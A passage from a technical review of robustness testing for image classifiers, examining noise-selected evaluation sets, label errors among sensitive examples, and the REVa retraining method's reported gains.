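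The group's comparison with CIFAR-10-C did not include a random sample of training images as a control, and one would help here too. If frost, glass blur and Gaussian noise still came out worst on the random sample, the developer could have found these weaknesses without scoring any images for noise sensitivity.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Many early comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks were unfair, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail. Researchers often compared large transformers trained on huge datasets with smaller convolutional networks. Nuhu and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem, since Swin V2 B started from pretrained weights and is much larger than ResNet-18.

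*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers a better-controlled comparison. It tests versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. OpenAI trained all the versions on the same dataset, some with a residual network to process the pictures and others with a transformer. The study corrupted pictures from six practical settings, including driving and manufacturing, in ways chosen to suit each setting. The transformer versions were substantially more accurate than the residual ones on clean pictures and more robust to the corruptions.

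*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) also finds that transformers are generally more robust than residual networks. It then compares CLIP and DINO v2, two transformers of the same design and size that were trained by different methods. On all three datasets, DINO v2 was more robust to JPEG compression, contrast and brightness changes, fog, Gaussian noise and glass blur, but neither model was more robust to every type of perturbation. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one transformer holds for another, even if the two have the same architecture.

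Tests on the 15 standard corruptions would also miss some differences between architectures. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that transformers are especially vulnerable to phase perturbations. Any picture can be broken down into waves of light and dark, and a phase perturbation shifts the positions of these waves. Subtle shifts reduced the robustness of transformers more steeply than that of residual networks. A developer who tests only the standard blur, weather, noise and digital effects could therefore wrongly conclude that two architectures fail in the same way.

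All of these results are averages over many pictures, so they can't show whether the same pictures are fragile for both kinds of model. Results on whether attacks transfer don't settle this either. According to the review, a single adversarial perturbation is unlikely to fool both a vision transformer and a large residual network. But the same eagle photograph could lie close to both models' boundaries and need a different perturbation to cross each one.

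### Why a set can be unfair to the network that chose it

An image gets into a noise-selected set partly because it is difficult for most networks and partly because the selecting model is unusually weak on it. Another network may not have the same weakness, so it will tend to do better on the set even if it is no more robust overall.

Suppose networks A and B are equally robust. For each of them, the images' error rates under noise follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. A chooses the fifth of the images on which it does worst. To keep things simple, assume that it knows its true error rates and that the two networks' error rates follow a joint bell curve. The result depends on how closely the two sets of error rates are correlated:

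| Correlation between A's and B's error rates | Share of A's set that B would also choose | A's error on the set | B's error on the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 78% | 50% |
| 0.6 | About 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.8 | About 65% | 78% | 72% |
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 78% |

At a correlation of 0.6, B appears to be 11 points better than A when the set is chosen using A, and 11 points worse when it is chosen using B. The robust photographs that Pestana and colleagues collected probably show the same effect in reverse, since choosing images that a network handles well makes that network look better than it is.

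Research on text gives clearer evidence because it tested many models on sets chosen using many other models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 pretrained language models and four tasks. Two tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

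For each selecting model, which they call the adversary, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the text. They removed the test examples that most of these classifiers got right and repeated the process until few easy examples were left. Then they tested all 18 models on the remaining examples.

Stronger adversaries generally produced sets that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, one of the sentence tasks, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left by the strongest adversary. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. Difficulty therefore transferred well between these models, all of which are transformers.

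The ranking of the models was less stable. It changed with the choice of adversary, even when the group excluded cases where a model was tested on its own adversarial set. One reason may be that scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few examples could change a model's rank. On the two common-sense tasks, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

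Models also did much worse when they came from the same pretrained model as the adversary, even though the group had fine-tuned them separately from it. Training a new copy from the same starting point may therefore not remove the disadvantage. The connection can be even closer with a noise-selected set, because the network under test is often the one that selected the examples.

This bias matters more for comparing networks than for studying one network's weaknesses. For a comparison, the tester could combine the rankings of several networks and leave those networks out of the test. If they were still tested, combining their rankings would spread the disadvantage among them without removing it, and the test would also remain unfair to any other network that resembles them.

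### How to test for transfer

Nuhu and colleagues do not report testing one network on a set chosen by another. A simple experiment on CIFAR-10 could do this with their three existing designs. A tester would train each design five times with different random starting weights, giving 15 networks. Each network would then score every training image twice, with separate noise draws. Each round of scoring would produce a list of the most sensitive 20% of images in each class.

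The tester would then count the images that each pair of lists shares. Two random lists of 10,000 images, chosen from 50,000, would share about 2,000, or 20%. Chance would rarely move that overlap by more than one percentage point, so even an overlap of 25% would show that some fragility transfers. But 25% would still be much too low for one network's list to replace another's.

A perfect overlap isn't a realistic target, because even the same network produces a somewhat different list when it sees new noise. The result needs three comparisons:

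| Lists compared | What differs between them | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained network, scored twice | Noise draws | 15 |
| Same design, trained separately | Noise draws and training run | 30 for each choice of noise draws |
| Different designs | Noise draws, training run and architecture | 75 for each choice of noise draws |

If the average overlaps were 75%, 60% and 55%, most of the disagreement would come from the noise and the training run, and changing the architecture would lower the overlap by only another 5 points. If they were 75%, 70% and 30%, the architecture would be the main cause of the disagreement. Someone who measured only the last overlap could mistake ordinary variation between training runs for a difference between architectures.

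The tester should run the experiment once with the same noise for every network and once with noise tuned to each network, to see whether the choice changes the overlaps.

Overlap also doesn't distinguish an image just outside the top 20% from one at the very bottom. The tester should therefore measure each network's error on every other network's list, using fresh noise, and on a random list of the same size. If AllConvNet's list raises DenseNet's error almost as much as DenseNet's own list does, the set transfers well, even if the two lists share only half their images. The tester could also compare each network's error on its own list with its error on lists from separately trained copies, to measure how much its own list disadvantages it.

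The tester could also apply the 15 corruptions to the images in each of these lists and in the random one, to see whether the worst corruptions depend on the network that chose the images, the network being tested, or neither.

Scoring the images would take about 75 million predictions, or roughly 40 minutes at the speed Zhong and colleagues measured for small networks. Training the 15 networks would take much longer, but a first experiment may need fewer than five runs of each design.

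Adding a transformer would make the test more useful if it matched the convolutional networks in size and training data. The residual and transformer versions of CLIP would be a convenient pair because they share training data. But CLIP can classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training on that dataset, so its list would show which pictures are fragile for CLIP, not which of its own training examples are. The tester would have to account for that when comparing CLIP's list with the others.

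Text classifiers would need a different kind of neighbor, since a sentence has no pixels to brighten or darken. Random typing errors or replacement words could work, but changing "not" to "now" can reverse the correct answer. A person would have to check a sample of the altered sentences before the tester could assume that the original labels still apply.

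## Do sensitive examples show a fault in the model or in the data?

An eagle photograph can end up in a noise-selected set because the network learned a poor boundary around eagles. It may also be there because it has the wrong label, shows a bird that people can't identify, or is a rare case that the network memorized. The repair depends on the cause. Training on noisy images may fix a poor boundary, but a person has to correct a wrong label, and a rare case may need more pictures like it.

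### How each cause produces a high score

A robustness test should find examples that are sensitive because the network's decision boundary is poor. In these cases, the photograph is ordinary and its label is right. The network might, for example, rely on the fine texture of a bird's feathers, which noise destroys while leaving the bird's outline clear.

Suppose someone filed a clear eagle photograph under "kite". A large network can memorize this label and answer "kite" for the clean photograph. But it has also learned from the correctly labeled eagles in the training set, so a little noise may be enough to change its answer to "eagle". If the network labels 40 of the 50 noisy neighbors "eagle" with a confidence of 0.9, the misprediction score is 40 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.72. The photograph ranks near the top because the score counts these 40 correct answers as errors.

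The shuffled-label experiment showed that adversarial training can make a network keep predicting wrong labels even under attack. Ordinary training does not make memorized labels robust to attack in this way.

A distant bird of prey in an ambiguous photograph could reasonably be labeled an eagle or a kite. If the network's confidences in the two labels are close, noise will switch its answer between them. Noise can also make a clear picture ambiguous. A 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR image has little detail to lose, and if people can't recognize the noisy copy either, the network's error is hardly a fault.

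A rare case might be an eagle chick covered in gray down. Its label is right, but it looks like few other eagles in the training set, so the network may learn the answer for that one picture. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, describe a standard measure of this:

memorization(*x*) = P(correct label for *x* after training with *x*) − P(correct label for *x* after training without *x*)

If networks label the chick correctly 98% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, its memorization score is 0.83. A typical eagle would score close to zero. The eagle mislabeled "kite" would score near 1, because "kite" counts as correct and few networks would give that answer without training on it. A high memorization score therefore doesn't distinguish a rare case from a wrong label.

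The per-input resilient analyzer (Algorithm 1 in *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*) filters out none of these images because it treats every label as correct. Checking the network's answers on the clean images first would remove few of them, since the network has usually memorized the labels. The paper describes the selected images as the worst clean images that a model may encounter in real use. That could be true of the eagle chick, but in real use the right answer for the mislabeled eagle would be "eagle".

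### How wrong labels could accumulate

Selecting the most sensitive images can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 1% of CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong and that all of those images rank among the most sensitive in their classes. These 500 images would make up 5% of a 10,000-image noise-selected set. If AllConvNet failed on all 500 under frost, its error would be about 38.5% on the other 9,500 images, compared with 41.6% on the whole set. Wrong labels at that rate couldn't explain the whole gap between this set and CIFAR-10-C, where AllConvNet's error under frost is below 30%.

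The ImageNet set is more exposed to label errors because it takes only 50 of about 1,200 images per class. If it included all 12 mislabeled images in each class, they would make up 24% of the set. A network with a 30% error rate on that set could then be misclassifying only about 8% of the correctly labeled images.

Indirect evidence comes from research on coresets, small parts of a training set used in place of the whole. *HyperCore* (2025) reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which a tenth of the training labels, 5,000 in all, were made wrong. One selection method, GraNd, keeps the images with the largest gradients early in training, meaning those that would change the network's weights most. A network trained on the 10,000 images that GraNd ranked highest reached only 25.4% accuracy, compared with about 71% when all the labels were right. With the top 5,000 images, it reached 10.6%, about the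 same as guessing. The mislabeled images could have made up that entire subset.

But herding did about as badly, reaching 26.0% with 10,000 images, even though it doesn't look for hard ones. It looks for images whose average features match those of the full data. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) also reports sharp drops for most methods when a tenth of the labels are wrong. One of the more stable methods picks images that the network repeatedly learns and forgets, so favoring difficult images doesn't always lead to a sharp drop.

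Accuracy alone can't show how many wrong labels a method picked, but researchers can count them if they changed the labels themselves. To run the same test on a noise-selected set, a tester could change 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, retrain the network, rank the images by misprediction score and count how many of the 500 relabeled images enter the set. Random selection would pick about 100. Real mistakes are probably more common between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, so the tester should also try swapping labels within such pairs.

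Images that are hard to learn also tend to be more vulnerable to attack. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, measured how strongly a network's loss responded to small changes in each image's pixels, averaged over the whole training run. When they attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the training images fell steadily as this average rose. They name mislabeling and atypicality as two reasons an image can be hard to learn. Either can raise the average, so a high average doesn't show which one is responsible.

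### Noise inside the network

Ren and colleagues tested whether noise reveals bad labels across a whole training set. They trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels. For each image, they measured "escape noise", the smallest amount of noise at which the network repeats its original answer in no more than half of the trials. They ran 1,000 trials per image. In the main version, they added Gaussian noise to the network's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) rather than to the image.

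With activation noise, the average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels rose, meaning that networks with worse labels were easier to disturb. The same pattern appeared in two other settings. There was no consistent relationship when the noise was added to the pixels or to the network's weights. The proposed explanation is that pixel noise can change the activations only in the ways that the earlier layers allow, while activation noise can push them in any direction.

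A developer therefore can't rely on a network's average sensitivity to pixel noise to estimate how many training labels are wrong. The experiment compares averages for whole networks, so it doesn't show whether pixel noise can find individual wrong labels. Within one network, a mislabeled eagle could be far more sensitive than the correctly labeled ones. A noise-selected set depends on how examples compare within one network, and the label-changing test described above would make that comparison directly.

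In another experiment, the group created ambiguity on purpose. They picked two CIFAR-10 classes at random, deleted every image in one and gave its label to half the images in the other. If the classes were "ship" and "horse", half the horses would now be labeled "ship", with nothing in the pictures to distinguish them from the other half. As activation noise increased, the network's answers for horses would shift steadily toward "ship". Pixel noise produced no such consistent shift. A tester who looks only at the wrong answers under pixel noise could therefore miss that a picture fits two labels equally well.

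Pixel noise does pick out unusual images. Ren and colleagues compared stability under noise with the consistency score, which measures how reliably networks label an image correctly when they haven't trained on it. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, images with higher consistency scores kept their predictions better under pixel noise. These results are averages over many images, so individual images may not follow the trend closely. Wrong labels and rare cases can both produce a low consistency score, just as they can both produce a high memorization score, since the two scores add up to about 1.

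### Removing sensitive examples or training on them

Removing the most sensitive examples from the training set should help if they are mostly mislabeled or unrecognizable, while training on them should help if they are valid but difficult. Researchers have reported gains from both approaches.

Ravi Ganesh, Sekeh and Corso (2023), in *Can Deep Networks Be Highly Performant, Efficient And Robust Simultaneously?*, removed them. Their method, CAPER, first trains a network on all the images, usually for 50 passes. It then adds Gaussian noise to each image and measures how far the image's features move in the last convolutional layer. It deletes the images whose features moved most and continues training on the rest. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-10 over five runs:

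| Network | Images removed | All images kept | CAPER | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 2,500 | 94.04% | 94.44% | 93.19% |
| MobileNet | 125 | 93.50% | 93.62% | 92.31% |
| DenseNet | 100 | 95.13% | 95.20% | 93.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 95.63% | 95.79% | 95.27% |

Across these networks and two other datasets, CAPER beat ordinary training in all 12 combinations, by 0.07 to 1.34 points (about 0.5 on average). The results table doesn't include the spread between runs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

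The random removals look like a poor control. Deleting 100 of 50,000 images at random should hardly matter, yet DenseNet lost 1.25 points, while ResNet-50 lost only 0.36 points when 1,000 were deleted. Something else probably differed in those runs.

The number of deleted images also made little difference. On miniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, deleting 125 images raised VGG16's accuracy by 0.45 points, and deleting 2,500 raised it by 0.28. A few very bad images may cause most of the harm, or part of the gain may come from something other than the deletion.

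Ravi Ganesh and colleagues also report better robustness, with a gain of over 11.6% when they combined CAPER with existing adversarial training. In the main paper, they don't examine the labels of the deleted images, and CAPER doesn't use labels to find those images. The gains therefore don't show that the images were mislabeled.

Wang (2024), in *Boosting GNN Performance via Training Sample Selection Based on Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, did the opposite with Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations. A graph network sorts the papers by topic, using their text and citations. Wang's score uses no random noise and is high when the network places a paper far from those it is linked to. With training sets of equal size, test accuracy was 65.7% after training on the most noise-prone papers, 60.9% with Cora's standard training set and 49.3% with the most robust papers.

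That is a large difference, but it comes from one dataset, and Wang reports no repeated runs. The baseline is also low, since graph networks of this kind commonly reach about 80% with the standard training set. Wang also doesn't say whether the selection excluded the test papers. If it didn't, some of them may have ended up in the training set.

Shinde and Madabhushi (2025), in *Data-Efficient and Robust Coreset Selection via Sparse Adversarial Perturbations*, found that whether stable or sensitive images make better training data depends on how much data the network gets. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by their sensitivity to one-step adversarial perturbations and trained ResNet-18 networks on parts of the ranking. Stable images worked better in very small subsets, such as 1% of the data (an average of 50 images per class), while sensitive images worked better once the subset exceeded 20% to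 30% of the data. Their methods showed gains of up to 15.1% over DeepFool, another attack-based method, but did about as well as random selection in medium-sized subsets.

EasyCore, the method that Ramesh and colleagues propose, trains only on the easiest images. On ImageNet, it shows a similar reversal in clean accuracy:

| Share of images kept | Clean accuracy, easiest images | Clean accuracy, random images | Accuracy under attack, easiest | Accuracy under attack, random |
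|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37.9% | 35.2% | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 58.4% | 61.6% | 21.1% | 17.8% |
| 40% | 66.9% | 69.4% | 19.5% | 16.1% |

Training on the easiest images gave better accuracy under attack at every subset size, but the attack could change each color value by only 0.4 of a brightness step. On CIFAR-100, with 60% of the images and a limit of 0.8 steps, EasyCore reached 31.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 24.5% for random images, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 72.0% compared with 73.8%. Whether hard images help can therefore depend on whether the developer cares more about clean accuracy or robustness.

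The reversal makes sense if a network trained on 50 images per class needs typical ones to learn what each class looks like. Once it has thousands, another typical image adds little, while an unusual one can help it learn the boundary between two classes. CAPER, by contrast, keeps between 80% and 99.8% of the CIFAR images, so the network still trains on many sensitive ones and loses only the most extreme. Those may be the most likely to be mislabeled or unrecognizable, but gains this small can be explained without assuming that.

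Cora doesn't fit this pattern. Its standard training set has 140 papers, about 5% of the total, and the noise-prone papers still did best. But a graph network also uses the text and links of papers whose labels it doesn't see, so it doesn't have to learn what a typical paper looks like from the training papers alone.

None of these studies ranks examples by misprediction score. CAPER and the graph score don't use the label, while the misprediction score counts every prediction that differs from the label as an error. A noise-selected set may therefore contain more wrong labels than the examples in either of those studies, and their results can't show whether its images would help or harm training.

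### Checks that would separate the causes

A tester could mix 500 images from the noise-selected set with 500 random training images, hide the given labels and ask several people to label each image. The random images are needed for comparison because people also make mistakes, especially on 32-by-32-pixel images. If 10% of the sensitive images and 2% of the random ones were mislabeled, sampling error would rarely change that 8-point difference by more than 3 points. The same people should also label some noisy copies to find out how many are still recognizable.

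The tester could also score each image with networks that never trained on it. This means dividing the training set into five parts and training five networks, each on four of the parts, so that every network can score the part it hasn't seen. One network gives only one answer for each clean image, so the tester should repeat this with several different divisions. Together, the two checks give a different pattern for each cause:

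| Cause | Labels that people give | Answers from networks that never trained on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Poor boundary | The given label | The given label when clean, often another one under noise |
| Wrong label | A different label, with broad agreement | Usually the label that people give |
| Ambiguity | Several labels | Divided, or low in confidence |
| Memorized rare case | The given label | Usually a wrong one, even when clean |

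Some images will fit more than one row. A rare bird can also have the wrong label, for example.

The tester should then report the network's error on the whole set and again without the images that people agreed were mislabeled. Accepting any label that several people gave would be fairer for ambiguous images. Deleting every image that the unseen networks get wrong would also remove the eagle chick and other valid rare cases. The random comparison images need the same cleaning, because label errors left in them would hide part of the real difference between the two sets.

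## Does retraining on the revealed weaknesses work?

A developer who learns that a network fails in frost can train it on frosty pictures. *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models* applies this idea in a procedure called REVa (Robustness Enhancement via Validation), which uses the noise-selected set to find the worst corruption in each of four categories, then retrains the network with those corruptions added. When Nuhu and colleagues test the retrained network on distorted held-out images, errors fall a lot, but it is hard to tell how much the noise-selected set contributed.

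### How REVa trains the network

REVa extends AugMix, a training method that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed to make networks cope with unfamiliar distortions. AugMix makes three altered copies of a training photograph, each by applying a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colors. It blends the copies using random weights, then blends that mixture with the original photograph to produce an unusual but still recognizable image.

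For every training photograph, REVa uses three versions:

- The original.
- An AugMix copy. The list of possible operations now also includes the worst corruption from each category, at the third of five severity levels. For AllConvNet, these are frost, contrast, glass blur and Gaussian noise.
- An adversarial copy, which projected gradient descent computes in 40 steps. For CIFAR images, it can change each color value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

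Training then minimizes a loss with three terms:

loss = *L*(*p*_orig, *y*) + β · JS(*p*_orig, *p*_augmix) + α · *L*(*p*_adv, *y*)

Here *y* is the correct label, and each *p* is the network's list of confidences for one version of the photograph. The first term is the ordinary training loss, normally the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. If the network gives "eagle" a confidence of 0.9 on the original, this term is 0.11.

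The second term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the network's confidences differ between the original and the AugMix copy. With *M* as the average of the two lists, it is:

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*Mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log(*qᵢ*/*Mᵢ*)

If the model gives the original 0.9 for "eagle" and 0.1 for "kite", and gives the copy 0.5 for each, the divergence is about 0.10. It is 0 when the lists match and 0.69 when they have no label in common. This term ignores the correct label, so it rewards only consistency.

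The third term is the ordinary loss on the adversarial copy. If the model gives "eagle" a confidence of 0.2 there, the loss is 1.61 before weighting.

Nuhu and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to (1 − α) times AugMix's weight, so the consistency term has half the weight it has in AugMix. They also compare each original image with one AugMix copy instead of two, a variant that Hendrycks and colleagues found less effective. REVa's consistency training is therefore weaker than AugMix's, and its other parts must compensate.

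The group used the noise-selected images only to identify the four corruptions and gave them no special treatment in this training. All six attacks counted as weaknesses, so the images didn't determine the choice of attack. The group used projected gradient descent because it improved performance more than the other attacks.

### The reported gains

The table gives error rates on held-out images, in percent. Each cell lists the rates for ordinary training, AugMix and REVa, in that order. The corruption column averages over 15 corruptions at five severities, and the adversarial column averages over six attacks.

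| Dataset | Network | Clean | Corruption | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AllConvNet | 6.1 / 6.5 / 6.3 | 31.6 / 15.6 / 10.9 | 53.1 / 24.1 / 12.2 |
| | DenseNet | 5.8 / 4.9 / 5.1 | 29.1 / 11.6 / 9.0 | 54.7 / 22.4 / 10.9 |
| | Wide residual network | 5.2 / 4.9 / 5.2 | 27.5 / 11.2 / 9.0 | 56.0 / 20.1 / 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | AllConvNet | 25.1 / 25.6 / 25.0 | 56.7 / 42.7 / 34.8 | 66.8 / 46.9 / 29.2 |
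| | DenseNet | 28.6 / 24.5 / 22.8 | 55.5 / 36.9 / 33.0 | 67.6 / 41.6 / 29.2 |
| | Wide residual network | 27.9 / 24.2 / 24.0 | 52.5 / 35.3 / 32.6 | 65.9 / 39.9 / 29.7 |

AugMix accounts for most of the improvement on corrupted images. For AllConvNet on CIFAR-10, it lowers the error by 16 percentage points, and REVa lowers it by another 5. The baselines look sound, since Hendrycks and colleagues reported similar errors for this network (30.8% with ordinary training and 15.0% with AugMix).

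On the 100-class portion of ImageNet, REVa lowered ResNet-18's corruption error from 57.0% to 39.4% and its adversarial error from 93.4% to 36.1%. AugMix reached about 46% corruption error and 48% adversarial error. ResNet-18's clean error rose by about 0.1 points, from 18.5%.

The transformer Swin V2 B had a corruption error of 30.1% with ordinary training, 27.5% with AugMix and 23.7% with REVa. But REVa raised its error on clean pictures from 7.2% to 8.5%, so the paper's claim that REVa matches ordinary training on clean pictures is less accurate for this network.

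### Training on part of the test

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tell researchers not to train networks on the benchmark's corruptions. The benchmark is meant to measure how well networks handle distortions they haven't seen, much as people can cope with a new Instagram filter. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask anyone who does train on the corruptions to say so clearly. Researchers may train on other distortions, including uniform noise.

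AugMix follows this rule. Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that change contrast, brightness, color or sharpness, and used no noise or blur. REVa puts some of these distortions back, as Nuhu and colleagues disclose. The comparison with AugMix is still uneven, because REVa trains on four of the 15 test corruptions and AugMix trains on none.

Training on frost makes sense for a developer who expects frost, but an average benchmark error of 10.9% no longer estimates how well AllConvNet would perform in conditions that nobody anticipated.

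The group also tested a version called REVa−, which keeps the adversarial images and the new loss but uses AugMix's original operations. These are the corruption errors:

| Dataset | Network | AugMix | REVa− | REVa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 11.6% | 15.6% | 9.0% |
| | Wide residual network | 11.2% | 11.4% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 36.9% | 37.5% | 33.0% |
| | Wide residual network | 35.3% | 35.9% | 32.6% |
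| ImageNet, 100 classes | ResNet-18 | about 46% | 47.2% | 39.4% |
| | Swin V2 B | 27.5% | 28.7% | 23.7% |

REVa− does slightly worse than AugMix in nearly every row, so REVa's advantage on corruptions comes from the added corruption types. This fits the results in the AugMix paper, where adversarial training alone lowered AllConvNet's corruption error on CIFAR-10 only from 30.8% to 28.1%.

DenseNet's 15.6% is probably a mistake. The figure, 15.603, appears three times in *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*: as AllConvNet's corruption error with AugMix, as DenseNet's corruption error with REVa−, and as DenseNet's adversarial error with REVa−. The AllConvNet figure is plausible because it is close to the 15.0% in the AugMix paper. At least one of the two DenseNet figures is probably a copying error. The other five rows support the same conclusion.

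### Does the improvement spread to other corruptions?

REVa could lower the average error over all 15 corruptions by reducing errors only on the four it trained on. The wide residual network's average on CIFAR-10 is 2.2 points lower with REVa than with AugMix. An improvement of about 8 points on each of those four corruptions, with no change on the other 11, would produce that difference. For AllConvNet, the improvement on each of the four would have to be about 18 points.

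AllConvNet's improvement did spread to other corruptions, at least on CIFAR-10. REVa had a lower error than REVa− on all 15 corruptions. Gaussian noise was the only noise type added, but errors under impulse and shot noise fell too. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. The three noise types may overlap.

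Retraining was less successful on blur. On CIFAR-100, adding glass blur and the other corruptions left AllConvNet worse than REVa− on motion and defocus blur. The group suspects that glass blur makes the network concentrate on local distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur didn't prepare networks for other kinds.

The group's significance tests also suggest that REVa's gains over AugMix were uneven. The group used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether they mostly favor one method. For CIFAR-100 corruptions, the *p*-values were 0.30 for DenseNet and 0.27 for the wide residual network. If REVa had been better on all 15 corruptions, the two-sided *p*-value would have been 2/2¹⁵, or about 0.00006. Values near 0.3 mean that AugMix had lower error on at least three corruptions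 for each network, even though REVa's average error was about 3 to 4 points lower. Large gains on the added corruptions could explain REVa's lower averages.

Some of the *p*-values can't be right as described. The paper gives 0.00 for Swin V2 B under the six attacks, both against ordinary training and against AugMix. Six pairs of results have only 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of wins and losses, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, for a two-sided test and 1/64, or about 0.02, for a one-sided test. Either the test used more than six pairs, or the values are wrong.

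Even a valid *p*-value here wouldn't show whether the result would hold in another training run. The test compares errors across distortions for one set of trained networks, and the tables don't show how much results vary between runs.

The group could separate the direct gains from the wider ones without training anything new. It already has each network's error under every corruption, so it could report the average over the 11 that REVa didn't train on. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made one extra corruption per category, outside the main 15, which would provide another test. A stricter experiment would leave every kind of blur out of training and test only on blur.

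### Would another set choose the same corruptions?

REVa− shows that adding corruptions helps, but it doesn't show that using a noise-selected set leads to better choices of corruptions than using an ordinary set would. Three of the categories have four corruptions and the fourth has three, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192 ways to take one from each. Nuhu and colleagues retrain each network with only one of these combinations.

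A random sample of training images would be a useful control here, as it would have been in the group's comparison with CIFAR-10-C. If the random sample and the noise-sensitive images gave the same list of four corruptions, REVa would train the network the same way with either set, and ranking the images by noise sensitivity would have added nothing to the repair.

If the lists differed, a tester could retrain the network with each one and compare the results on new images. A few randomly chosen combinations would make a useful third group. If they worked as well as the worst corruptions, the gain would come from adding more variety to AugMix, and the diagnosis wouldn't matter much.

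Other evidence suggests that a known weakness can be easy to repair without finding fragile images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after distorting a random share of the training images. They tried Gaussian noise, blur and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to their lowest or highest value. They repeated each experiment ten times.

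With the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, networks trained on clean images labeled only about 25% of the noisy test images correctly. Distorting 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. For the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to over 80%.

These are large gains from images chosen at random. However, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network on the same kind and strength of distortion it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks perform under unfamiliar conditions. The paper should also be read with some caution because several of its references look like placeholders, with names such as "A., A. and B., A."

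### How strong were the attacks?

The adversarial results are harder to believe than the corruption results. After REVa training, AllConvNet mislabels 6.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and only 8.3% of those attacked with projected gradient descent. If the attack could change each color value by 8 brightness steps, as it did during training, this result would be extraordinary.

In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) attacked a different residual network with that limit, using 50 steps of projected gradient descent. A network trained only on clean images classified 0.00% of the attacked images correctly. Adversarial training on every image raised this to 36.1% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 73.9%.

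The attack in the REVa experiments looks weak, because the ordinary AllConvNet still classified about 45% of the attacked images correctly. With AugMix, which includes no adversarial training, the network classified about 82% correctly. Nuhu and colleagues don't give the size of the test perturbations, but the results probably show better resistance to a weak attack.

The figures for the basic iterative method, another multi-step attack, also disagree. The paper's introduction gives the ordinary AllConvNet an error of about 80% under this attack, while its results table gives 43.6%. Different settings could explain the gap, but the paper doesn't mention any.

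REVa raises AllConvNet's clean error by only 0.2 points compared with ordinary training, which is another reason to check the training attack. Its loss weights adversarial images half as much as clean ones, which should limit the increase, but 0.2 points is still small. Running the AutoAttack suite that RobustBench uses, with a stated limit of 8 steps, would show how much of the robustness is real.

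AugMix is also an unfair baseline here because, unlike REVa, it did not train on adversarial images. REVa− did, so it is a better comparison. The added corruptions seem to help against these attacks as well, lowering the wide residual network's adversarial error on CIFAR-10 from 17.9% to 10.6% and ResNet-18's on ImageNet from 38.4% to 36.1%.

For DenseNet on CIFAR-100, REVa− had an adversarial error of 42.4%, slightly higher than AugMix's 41.6%. This is especially odd because training on adversarial images should have helped against adversarial attacks.

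### Concentrating on the fragile images

REVa uses fragile images to choose distortions and then trains on all images alike. A developer could instead give fragile images extra training. In a 2023 conference paper, Nuhu and colleagues used each input's robustness to guide adversarial training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim similarly apply a stronger training penalty to images that are more vulnerable to attack.

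Asante and colleagues compared this kind of targeting with random selection. Their method, AGAT, makes one altered copy of each image by flipping it, shifting it, changing its shape or erasing part of it. It then divides the change in the network's raw scores by the size of the change in the pixels. In each small batch of training images, AGAT turns the 20% with the highest ratios into adversarial examples and leaves the rest clean.

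These are the accuracies under attack, averaged over three runs:

| Images attacked during training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.1% | 14.2% |
| Random 20% | 32.0% | 10.2% |
| 20% chosen by margin in raw scores | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| 20% with the least stable neighborhoods (AGAT) | 38.5% | 18.3% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing images by their raw scores on the clean version was no better than choosing at random, while looking at an altered copy added 6.5 points. This suggests that altered copies contain information about fragility that scores on the clean image don't capture. AGAT also had higher clean accuracy than random selection on both datasets.

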